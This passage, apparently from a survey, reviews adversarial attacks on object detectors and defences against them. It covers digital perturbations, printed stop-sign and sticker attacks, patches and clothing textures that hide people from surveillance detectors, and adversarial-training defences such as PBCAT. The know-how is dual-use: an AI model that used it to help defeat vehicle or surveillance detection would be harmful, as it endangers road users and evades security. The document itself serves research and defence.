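Xie and colleagues attacked four publicly available versions of Faster R-CNN on the full VOC 2007 test set. Two had the VGG-16 backbone and two had ZFNet, a smaller network. The mAP scores were:

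| Backbone | Training images | Clean | DAG | DAG, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 + 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 + 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

Training on more ordinary data raised accuracy on clean images but did not protect the detectors from attack. The detectors trained on more data scored slightly lower under attack, though two pairs of networks are too few to generalize from.

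The last column reports a control. Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows, the columns or both in each perturbation, added the shuffled perturbation to the image, and averaged the results over three random shuffles. Shuffling keeps the same values, so the perturbation's average and maximum size are unchanged, yet the detectors lost less than half a point. Noise of this strength is therefore not enough by itself to break the detectors. The control does not show which property of the arrangement matters, because shuffling destroys both the fine pattern among neighbouring pixels and its alignment with the objects in the photograph.

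### Carrying a perturbation to another network

To test transfer attacks, Xie and colleagues tried each perturbation on the other networks, and on R-FCN, a two-stage detector that they never used to compute one. Each row below shows the mAP of five detectors under the same perturbations, with "07" and "07+12" for the training data:

| Perturbation from | ZFNet 07 | ZFNet 07+12 | VGG-16 07 | VGG-16 07+12 | R-FCN (ResNet-101) |
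|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet 07+12 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 74.68 |
| VGG-16 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 74.79 |
| VGG-16 07+12 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 72.78 |
| Both 07+12 networks, summed | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 67.25 |

Perturbations transferred well between networks with the same backbone but poorly between networks with different ones. Shared training images don't explain the transfer within a backbone. Xie and colleagues trained two ZFNet detectors on separate sets of photographs, and perturbations made for the first still cut the second's mAP from 56.03 to 25.40.

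Sharing a backbone also mattered more than sharing a task when a perturbation computed on one network was applied to another. A perturbation computed on a VGG-16 segmentation network, which labels every pixel, lowered the VGG-16 detector from 68.88 to 56.33 on a set of 687 images. One computed on the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63.

Adding two perturbations together made the attack more effective against R-FCN, which it had no access to. R-FCN lost 10.8 points to the sum and at most 5.3 to either perturbation alone. The sum is a larger perturbation, but a shuffled version of it left R-FCN at 77.71, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. R-FCN still scored 67.25 under the summed perturbation, which is good enough for a working detector. DAG did severe damage when it had full access to the target, but much less when it didn't.

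### Attacking the proposals or the features

Two attacks from 2018 tried to improve on this by aiming at parts that many detectors share. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, chose the region proposal network. If it proposes nothing useful, the second stage has nothing to classify, whatever its design. Their attack, RAP, lowers this loss:

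$$L = \sum_j z_j\left[\log s_j + (\Delta x_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\right]$$

The factor $z_j$ is 1 for proposals that overlap a true object and have an objectness score $s_j$ above 0.4, and 0 for the rest. The logarithmic term lowers those scores. The squared terms push the four corrections that the network applies to each anchor towards an absurdly large value, $\tau = 100{,}000$, which ruins the shape of the box. With $\tau$ this large, the gradient of a squared term is about 200,000 times that of the correction, and RAP rescales each step to a fixed length. If the code follows the published formula, the box terms must therefore determine nearly all of the step's direction, and the objectness term has little effect.

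Li and colleagues ran their attack for 210 iterations on each of 3,000 random COCO validation images. AP50 for Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 fell from 59.2 to 5.1, while random Gaussian noice left it at 58.7. Deeper backbones held up somewhat better, with ResNet-152 keeping an AP50 of 17.3, but every run used all 210 iterations, so a longer attack might have closed the gap. The attack transferred only modestly to R-FCN, even though R-FCN also has a proposal network, the component the attack targets. The best single perturbation lowered R-FCN's AP50 from 60.1 to 52.0, and a scaled sum of five lowered it to 47.0.

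*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduced UEA, which attacks the backbone's features. UEA trains a generator network to turn clean images into adversarial ones. The training loss includes DAG's sum over proposals and a feature loss, which pulls the feature maps at two layers of VGG-16 towards a fixed random map, mainly where there are objects. Two further terms keep the output close to the original image.

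Wei and colleagues trained UEA's generator on the VOC 2007 trainval images. Once trained, it needs no gradients from the target detector and takes 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 for DAG. Both attacks lowered a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 70 to 5. On SSD, which has no proposals for DAG to target, DAG lowered mAP from 68 to 64, while UEA lowered it to 20. Most of UEA's effect on SSD disappeared when Wei and colleagues removed the feature loss. Both detectors use VGG-16, however, so the experiment doesn't test whether UEA works across backbones.

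UEA is fast enough to make attacks on video practical. On ImageNet VID, a set of labelled video clips, it lowered the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN from 43 to 3 and that of SSD from 50 to 6 when the detectors processed each frame separately.

### Choosing the kind of failure

DAG, RAP and UEA cause whatever errors happen to result. TOG lets the attacker choose among vanished, invented and relabelled objects. It needs no proposal network, so it also works directly on one-stage detectors. *TOG* gives results for ten steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. YOLOv3-D and YOLOv3-M are YOLOv3 with a large and a small backbone, and SSD300 and SSD512 differ in input size:

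| Dataset and detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Relabelling, likeliest wrong class | Relabelling, least likely class | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv3-D | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| VOC, YOLOv3-M | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 20.4 |
| VOC, SSD300 | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 31.8 |
| VOC, SSD512 | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 46.2 |
| COCO, YOLOv3-D | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 12.7 |

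These scores show that the detectors failed, but not whether they failed in the way the attacker intended, since mAP can be near zero both when a detector returns no boxes and when it returns many false ones. Chow and colleagues therefore define a separate success rate for each goal. For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers any longer. For relabelling, the box must stay roughly in place and carry the chosen wrong label. The rule for fabrication is much weaker, since an image counts as a success if the detector returns even one more box than before.

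### One perturbation for every image

The last column of the table shows results for a single perturbation that the attacker adds to every photograph. Computing it took 12,800 training images and, for YOLOv3-M, eight hours, but applying it takes about a thousandth of a second. It is weaker than a perturbation made for each image, but it shows that a fixed pattern can do great damage without lining up with the objects, which partly answers a question left open by Xie and colleagues' shuffling. *TOG* describes this as a black-box attack. The attacker needs no access to the detector's internals when applying the pattern, but computes it on the victim detector itself, with full knowledge of its parameters.

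*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) changes only a small square of the image, whose pixels can take any value. To train the patch, the attacker pastes it into each image and labels it as the only object there, with a chosen class. The attacker then adjusts the patch's pixels to reduce the detector's loss on this false label. As a result, the detector concentrates its boxes on the patch and misses the real objects.

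A patch of 20 × 20 pixels in the top left corner, labelled as a television, cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN on VOC 2007 from 75.10 to 0.98. After the same 200,000 iterations, a patch labelled "cow" left an mAP of 0.38, while one labelled "boat" left 33.50. The paper's text gives an mAP of 0 for an untargeted patch on Faster R-CNN, but its table gives 2.90. The table also gives an mAP of 0.00 for YOLO, although the twenty class scores average 3.4. Seven of those scores are 9.1, which is what a class gets under the eleven-point rule when the top-ranked box is right and the detector finds almost nothing else.

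Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, pointed out a more serious flaw in DPatch. The procedure never clips pixels to the valid range, so the patch may contain colours brighter than white or darker than black. When they rebuilt the attack on YOLOv3 with COCO images, the unclipped patch lowered AP50 from 55.4 to 9.2, while the clipped patch lowered it only to 39.6. The clipped test also varied the patch's position, rotation and brightness at random, which made the attack harder, so clipping doesn't account for the whole difference.

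Under the same harder conditions, Lee and Kolter reduced mAP to 13.8 with a simpler method that directly raises the loss against the true boxes. They suspect that DPatch struggles because its false target contains only the patch, so once the detector recognises the patch, the loss does little to suppress other detections. A printed version of their patch also worked in front of a webcam.

The missing clipping may also explain a strange result in *DPatch*. A patch made using Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's mAP to 0.02, while a patch made using YOLO itself reduced it only to 1.85. Pixel values far outside the normal range could disrupt almost any network, not just the one used to compute them.

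### Four attacks on the same detector

The papers behind these attacks used different detectors and images. Chow and colleagues ran four of the attacks on one Faster R-CNN with a clean mAP of 67.37 on VOC. They also measured structural similarity (SSIM), a score of how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images:

| Attack | mAP | Seconds per image | Largest pixel change (of 255) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
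| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 87 | 0.652 |

Chow and colleagues rank their own attack, TOG, as the most powerful, but it leads DAG by less than one point and changes the images far more. Both attacks destroy the detector's accuracy, so TOG is better described as the faster of the two. UEA did worse here than in its own paper partly because its generator outputs 300 × 300 pixel images, which had to be enlarged to 600 × 600 for this detector.

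UEA transferred best of the four attacks. Its perturbations from Faster R-CNN lowered the score of YOLOv3-D, which has a different backbone, from 83.43 to 51.92, while the other three attacks left it above 79. UEA's images seem to differ noticeably from the originals, with a largest change of 87 levels and an SSIM of 0.652, although Wei and colleagues describe them as almost the same. Chow and colleagues attribute the better transfer to this distortion.

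The TOG transfer results also only partly support the idea that perturbations transfer between detectors with the same backbone. Perturbations computed on the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN barely lowered the score of SSD300, which has the same backbone (76.11 to 75.80). Perturbations computed on SSD512, however, cut Faster R-CNN's score from 67.37 to 35.98. A shared backbone can help an attacker, but the result depends on which detector the attacker starts from.

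### Sorting the attacks by loss

Despite their different designs, most of these attacks follow the gradient of a loss that the detector already has. Zhang and Wang sorted the attacks known in 2019 by which loss they use, and by whether they push the detector towards a chosen false answer or merely away from the right one:

| Attack | Classification loss | Localisation loss |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | towards a false answer | not used |
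| DFool, PhyAttack | away from the right answer | not used |
| DAG, UEA | both | not used |
| DPatch | towards a false answer | towards a false answer |
| RAP | away from the right answer | towards a false answer |
| BPatch | away from the right answer | away from the right answer |

ShapeShifter and PhyAttack use physical objects, DFool targets stop signs and faces, and BPatch restricts the changes to one region of the image. Every attack in the table uses the classification loss, so a defence tested only against these attacks could still be vulnerable to A_loc, which uses only the localisation loss.

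Classification and localization losses do not cover every attack. UEA's feature loss is neither, and it accounts for most of that attack's transfer to SSD. RAP lowers the score for "object of any class", which Zhang and Wang count as classification and Chow and colleagues count as objectness. The later TOG vanishing and fabrication attacks also rely on objectness.

### What a failed attack leaves open

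A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists for that detector and image, even if the attack is a poor one. A detector is robust only if no permitted perturbation does serious harm, and a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find such a perturbation. In the DAG experiments, the VGG-16 detector kept 66.01 mAP under perturbations generated from ZFNet, which alone would suggest that it was robust, but perturbations generated from the VGG-16 detector itself reduced its mAP to 5.92.

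Resizing images can similarly make a detector look more robust than it is. Chow and colleagues computed perturbations for Faster R-CNN at 600 × 600 pixels, then shrank the attacked images to 300 × 300 before detection. The detector scored 62.89 mAP under DAG, close to its clean score of 65.33 at that size, and 50.15 under TOG. Shrinking the image does not protect the detector when the attacker computes the perturbation at the smaller size, as UEA's generator does by default. Under UEA, the same detector scored 3.86 mAP.

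## Physical trials with signs, patches and clothing

An attacker without access to the detector's computer can usually change only the objects in front of the camera. To fool the detector, a pattern on those objects must work after printing and from distances and angles that the attacker doesn't control. In 2017 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether any pattern could do this, and they tested it mainly with printed stop signs.

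### The case against worrying

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car. They used 100 of them to attack a YOLO detector trained on COCO, with three methods: FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, and L-BFGS, an optimiser that makes smaller changes. The FGSM budget was 51, more than six times the 8 common in digital studies. They cropped the signs, printed each original and its three attacked versions on A4 paper, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, this was about the same as seeing a real sign from a few metres away. Another 30 signs, attacked through a traffic-sign classifier, brought the total to 520 prints.

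The destruction rate in the table below is the share of attacked images that fool the detector as files but no longer do so after printing and photographing:

| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

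At 1.5 metres, the detector found attacked signs about as often as originals, so the perturbations had lost nearly all their effect. But it also missed 72% of the originals at that distance. The published destruction rates are consistent with counting only the signs whose original print the detector found, which would be 65 signs at half a metre and 28 at 1.5 metres. If so, the iterative attack's 86% destruction rate at 1.5 metres means it failed on 24 of 28 signs, and at half a metre it still worked on 44 of 65.

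Greater distance didn't always help the detector. At 0.5 metres, it found 47% of the FGSM prints made against the classifier, compared with 67% of the originals. At 1.5 metres, it found only 7% of the FGSM prints and 30% of the originals. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser patterns of the classifier attacks, which stay visible from further away.

They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times, recording two frames a second. The detector mistook one attacked sign for a sports ball in two frames and rarely made other mistakes. They reasoned that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames, and concluded that such attacks might not be a worry in many real circumstances. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints. They admitted that their attack was not ideal, because it tried to change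 all of YOLO's outputs, including the box coordinates, not just the stop-sign score.

Evtimov and colleagues had made physical stop signs that fooled traffic-sign classifiers, some with a poster over the whole sign and some with a few stickers. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos of those signs (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates or frame counts because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test.

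They attributed the difference to image preparation. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each sign from the frame and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels before classification, which removes most of the effect of distance and keeps the sign centred. A detector has to find the sign on its own, and its boxes are rarely exact, so the pattern reaches the classification layers at varying positions and sizes.

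The signs may also have failed simply because Evtimov and colleagues designed them to fool small classifiers, which made using them on YOLO or Faster R-CNN a transfer attack. DAG's digital perturbations had also lost most of their strength on a different backbone. The October test is therefore weak evidence about signs designed to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown such a sign.

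### Optimising over many views

A perturbation computed for one image can depend on fine detail. If a sign is 200 pixels wide in a close photograph and 50 pixels wide in a distant one, each pixel in the distant photograph averages a 4 × 4 block of pixels in the close one, so a checkerboard of light and dark pixels turns into plain grey.

To get around this, the attacker inserts the same pattern into many images at different sizes, positions and angles, and adjusts it to lower the detector's average score across these images. Changes that help in one view but not in others tend to average out. The resulting pattern is coarser and much easier to see. Researchers had already used this method, called Expectation over Transformation, against classifiers.

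Lu, Sibai and Fabry applied the idea in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017). They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each, and marked the sign's eight corners by hand so that software could map one pattern into every frame. They then changed the pattern by one brightness level at a time, for hundreds or thousands of steps. Faster R-CNN detected the unaltered sign in every frame. When they digitally inserted the three finished patterns, it detected the sign in 1 of 110 frames, 10 of 110 and 1 of 40.

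The printed versions did much worse. This table compares them with real signs filmed nearby:

| Pattern | Altered sign detected | Real sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 121 of 185 frames (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, most extreme | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

Only the third pattern clearly worked, and mostly in front of trees, where the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and the real one in 71 of 77. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and the real one in 80 of 128. Lu and colleagues suspected that poor contrast with the trees had helped the attack. The altered signs were 30 inches wide and the real ones 20, which made the altered signs easier to detect, so these counts may understate the attack's effect.

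Another test supports the explanation about fine detail. Halving an image's resolution and enlarging it again restored detection in all ten single-image attacks but in only 8 of 110 frames for the first multi-view pattern.

The same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) presented a video in which YOLO v2 detected a stop sign with two stickers on it only when the camera was close. The researchers gave no success rates and did not yet publish the algorithm.

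They supplied both the following year. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found that their first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image. They therefore placed and rotated the sign at random in every round of optimisation, and minimised

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(M\delta) + \mathrm{NPS}(M\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\left[\max_{b}\, P_{\text{stop}}\big(b;\; x + T(M\delta)\big)\right]$$

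Here $\delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $M$ confines it to the whole sign (a poster) or to two rectangles (stickers). The transformation $T$ moves and rotates the pattern together with the sign in scene $x$. The last term is the highest stop-sign probability among YOLO v2's 1,805 boxes, averaged over scenes and transformations. The attack succeeds when the highest probability is below the detection threshold. $\mathrm{TV}$, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because speckled patterns stopped working at a distance. $\mathrm{NPS}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

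Eykholt and colleagues filmed each sign while approaching it from 30 feet. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign:

| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
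| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The researchers designed the patterns on YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN rows show how well the attack transfers to another detector. The study does not report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign in the same places, so these rates have no baseline. Faster R-CNN also ran with a default confidence threshold of 80%, which makes misses more likely with or without an attack. Some or all of the 18.9% miss rate outdoors could therefore be ordinary error.

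Eykholt and colleagues also tried the reverse attack, with stickers that made YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs on a cupboard and an office wall. The false detections appeared in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

### ShapeShifter and the real sign beside it

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, included the missing control. They attacked a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, averaging the classification loss over its region proposals and over random sizes, positions and rotations of the sign. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. They designed one sign to be labelled "person", one to be labelled "sports ball", and a third to cause any error.

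Chen and colleagues photographed each sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle. The detector labelled the first sign "person" in 13 of the 15 and did not detect a stop sign in 14. It gave the "sports ball" sign its intended label in only 6 photographs but again missed the stop sign in 14. The third sign succeeded in 11. All three failed at the widest angle, 60 degrees, which the team had not simulated. With fainter versions of the three patterns, the detector missed the stop sign in only 2, 8 and 8 photographs.

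For the outdoor test, they placed each strong version next to a real stop sign in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles an hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in 1 of 405 frames, and did not recognise the other two as stop signs in any of their 445 and 367 frames. It usually detected nothing where the altered signs stood, but it labelled the first one "person" in 190 frames and the second "sports ball" in about 160.

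These drives show that a printed pattern can defeat a detector from a moving car at many successive distances. They also weaken the majority-vote argument, since voting over frames does not help when the detector is wrong on nearly all of them. The original finding that ordinary digital perturbations lose their effect when printed still holds, because every successful sign needed large, visible changes.

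The *ShapeShifter* signs were also specific to the detector they were designed to fool. Chen and colleagues ran the 15 indoor photographs of the third sign through seven other COCO-trained detectors, and six of them found a stop sign in every photograph. The "person" sign transferred better, and two of the seven detectors found a stop sign in only one or two photographs. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses would be much less likely to succeed.

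### Hiding people

Stop signs are convenient targets because they are flat and nearly identical, whereas people differ in shape, posture and clothing. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch that hides whoever carries it. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes how the printed patch hid people from YOLO. DPatch, by contrast, was meant to suppress every detection in an image when placed in one corner.

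A flat patch works only while it faces the camera. Hu and colleagues later designed fabrics, AdvTexture in 2022 and AdvCaT in 2023, that an attacker can sew into clothes so that the pattern covers most of the body and is visible from every side. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the cloth, and AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage.

### Would an attacker bother?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM, questioned whether such attacks resemble real security threats. They mainly criticised research on defences, which usually assumes that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only imperceptibly. They searched for a real product or system that would limit an attacker in this way and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing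 match, for instance, can crop the picture or add a border to evade an automatic filter, because viewers will tolerate the change.

They also argued that an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and from any angle, and neither requires knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs also blow over in the wind. The stickers that create phantom signs have an equally simple alternative, since shops sell T-shirts with road signs printed on them.

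The argument is persuasive against using robustness to tiny perturbations as a measure of security. A defence that holds at a perturbation budget of 8 may do nothing against a sticker, whose pixels can take any printable colour. The argument is weaker against visible attacks that people overlook. Drivers would notice a fallen sign and someone would put it back up, while a sign that looks merely faded or vandalised might stay for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny, but they don't strictly require attacks to be hard to notice.

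Clothing fits their categories better. They describe an intruder who must get past a face-recognition camera and human guards, and who can wear any disguise that doesn't arouse suspicion. A camouflage jacket that hides its wearer from a person detector would meet that condition. A defence against such a jacket has to handle large, strong patterns.

### Training against patches and textures

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a defence through adversarial training. They added two perturbations to each COCO training image. One changes pixel values across the whole image by at most 4 levels out of 255. The other changes them by up to 64 levels, but only in small patches on the objects.

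1. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The software places it at a random point, usually near the middle of the object's box. A fixed position would let the detector learn to work out the box from the patch.
2. The side of the patch is about 28% of the box's diagonal. On a square box, this covers 16% of the area.
3. The software divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 where the loss gradient is largest, since changes there do the most damage.
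4. One backward pass supplies the gradients for updating both the detector and the perturbations. Each batch is used eight times in a row, so the perturbations can build up without extra passes.

The last step avoids most of the computation needed to train against PGD. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for AdvOD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that uses only whole-image perturbations. Both methods start from a backbone already adversarially trained as a classifier.

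Li and colleagues tested three detectors: Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a transformer-based model. They computed each attack directly against the detector under test. PGDPatch puts a small patch on every object in COCO images. AdvPatch is the patch of Thys and colleagues, applied to people in the Inria dataset of photographs. For the two textures, software rendered a person in adversarial clothes in front of 130 background photographs. All scores are AP50:

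| Detector | Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvOD | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | AdvOD | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
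| DN-DETR | AdvOD | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT scores best in every column for all three detectors, but its gains vary a lot. On FCOS, it beats ordinary training by only 4 points under AdvPatch, and it leads AdvOD by 28 points mainly because AdvOD made that detector worse. DN-DETR remains weak against AdvTexture. The 60.2 for Faster R-CNN appears as 63.3 in two of the paper's other tables, apparently for the same model.

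With PBCAT, Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 for people fell slightly on Inria images, from 96.2 to 95.4, and rose on the rendered images, from 86.4 to 92.5. Li and colleagues give no clean score for all 80 COCO classes, so the effect on general detection accuracy is unknown.

Faster R-CNN trained on patches alone scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector, and less than 2 under each of the two textures, AdvTexture and AdvCaT. Adding the whole-image perturbation raised the scores to 72.8 for AdvPatch, 24.9 for AdvTexture and 19.5 for AdvCaT. Selecting squares by gradient produced most of the remaining gain against the textures. Ten other defences, most of which try to find and remove patches or filter out their effects, scored 6.0 or less against both textures.

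All these attacks were digital. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing and changes in lighting only weaken a pattern, and the A4 prints of 2017 support them on that point. They also tested PBCAT on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, indoors and outdoors. The PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, while an ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed them, but the paper gives no rates. If the clothes date from the original texture studies, nobody optimised them against PBCAT, which would make this an easier test than the digital ones. PBCAT also lacks the mathematical guarantee that certified patch defences offer.

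### Small trials and large test sets

One successful drive can prove that an attack pattern still works after it has been printed and filmed in daylight from a moving car. Scores on VOC or COCO cannot establish this. In the 2017 print tests, the iterative attack reduced detection to zero on the image files, but at 1.5 metres the detector recognised the printed signs as easily as the originals.

Trials are much less useful for estimating how often an attack works. The *ShapeShifter* drives produced 1,217 frames, but successive frames are nearly identical, and they come from three signs in one parking lot. If only half of all such signs worked, all three would still succeed one time in eight. Chen and colleagues also picked the strong versions for the drives after the faint ones did badly indoors. The same caution applies to failed attacks, so the few drives behind *NO Need to Worry* could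 not have shown that detectors were safe.

The VOC and COCO test images contain thousands of objects, many more than physical trials include, and anyone can run two detectors on the same images, whereas nobody can recreate the light in that parking lot. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a defence works across many kinds of object and whether it lowers accuracy on clean images. But the benchmark scores are averages over classes, which can hide a failure that would be serious on the road, such as missing every stop sign.

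Neither kind of test includes the rest of the vehicle. Eykholt and colleagues tested only the detector and left open whether their signs would also fool a complete driving system.

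## The first adversarially trained detectors, 2017 to 2022

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tried to improve detectors by training them on deliberately difficult examples. In the earliest of these projects, *A-Fast-RCNN*, Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017) wanted a detector that would recognise objects even when they were partly hidden or in an unusual pose. They were not trying to defend against attackers.

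### Training on generated occlusions

Wang and colleagues argued that even a very large dataset would miss many rare cases, such as a car partly hidden by an air conditioner, so they trained two more networks to generate them. Both networks change the detector's internal features instead of the image, because generating realistic pixels is much harder.

Their detector was Fast R-CNN, which pools the features under each proposal into a small grid, 6 × 6 cells in the version with the AlexNet backbone. The dropout network predicts which cells matter most for recognising the object and sets about a third of the grid to zero, as if something covered those parts. To prepare this network, Wang and colleagues slid a small window over the grid, erased the features under it, and recorded the position that raised the classification loss most. The other network rotates four groups of feature channels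 by different angles, which roughly corresponds to bending the object. The rotation is limited to 10 degrees because the network would otherwise usually have turned objects upside down.

The networks and the detector then train together. The detector learns to give the altered features their original labels, while the networks learn which alterations cause it the most trouble. One of the two images in each training batch stays unaltered. The scores on ordinary test images were:

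| Test set and score | Backbone | Fast R-CNN | A-Fast-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, mAP | VGG-16 | 69.1 | 71.4 |
| VOC 2007, mAP | ResNet-101 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| VOC 2012, mAP | VGG-16 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| COCO, AP50 | VGG-16 | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| COCO, COCO AP | VGG-16 | 25.7 | 27.1 |

The gain on COCO is larger at the lenient threshold than on average over all ten thresholds. This suggests that the training improved the detector's ability to recognise objects more than its ability to place boxes precisely, which would be expected because both networks attack only the classification loss.

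In experiments with AlexNet, the alterations helped most when the network generating them kept learning alongside the detector. The baseline scored 57.0 on VOC 2007, random masks raised this to 57.3, a dropout network that stopped learning raised it to 57.5, and one that kept learning raised it to 58.5. A simpler method, which picks out the hardest examples already in the dataset, did about as well overall. With VGG-16, it scored 69.9 on VOC 2007, below A-Fast-RCNN, and 69.8 on VOC 2012, slightly above it. The generated examples also caused some new mistakes. After training on bicycles with hidden wheels, the detector labelled a wheelchair as a bicycle.

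Wang and colleagues call their method adversarial, but it differs from adversarial training used as a defence. Test photographs contain many half-hidden cars, so training on them can raise clean accuracy. Training on perturbations computed from the loss gradient, which practically never occur by chance, prepares the detector for an attacker and usually lowers clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not test their detector under attack, so their results do not measure its robust accuracy.

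MTD (2019), CWAT (2021) and RobustDet (2022) followed, and these did aim at defence. Their developers reported large gains on VOC and COCO, but *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) found that the robustness of all three had been overestimated.

### Conflicting gradients

The simplest defence is to use adversarial training as for classifiers, but with the total detection loss. Zhang and Wang tried this but expected a problem, because that loss combines a classification loss and a localisation loss.

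They had found that an attack on either loss damages both tasks, which suggests that training against one attack should also help against the other. But they had also found that the gradients of the two losses differ in size and often in sign. Suppose that at one pixel the classification gradient is +0.3 and the localisation gradient is −0.2. FGSM uses only the sign of their sum, +0.1, so with a budget of 8 it brightens the pixel by 8 levels. An attack on localisation alone would have darkened the pixel by 8, so the joint attack's change at this pixel makes the boxes slightly better.

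Zhang and Wang also computed many adversarial versions of one photograph, each from a different random start and using one of the two losses. They plotted these images with t-SNE, a method that arranges complex data on a flat map so that similar items tend to be close together. The groups produced by the two losses overlapped, but each also covered a large area of its own.

### How MTD works

MTD, short for multi-task domain, never adds the two gradients together. It solves this problem:

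$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\bar{x}\,\in\,S_{\text{cls}}\,\cup\,S_{\text{loc}}} L\big(f_\theta(\bar{x}),\{y_k,b_k\}\big)\right]$$

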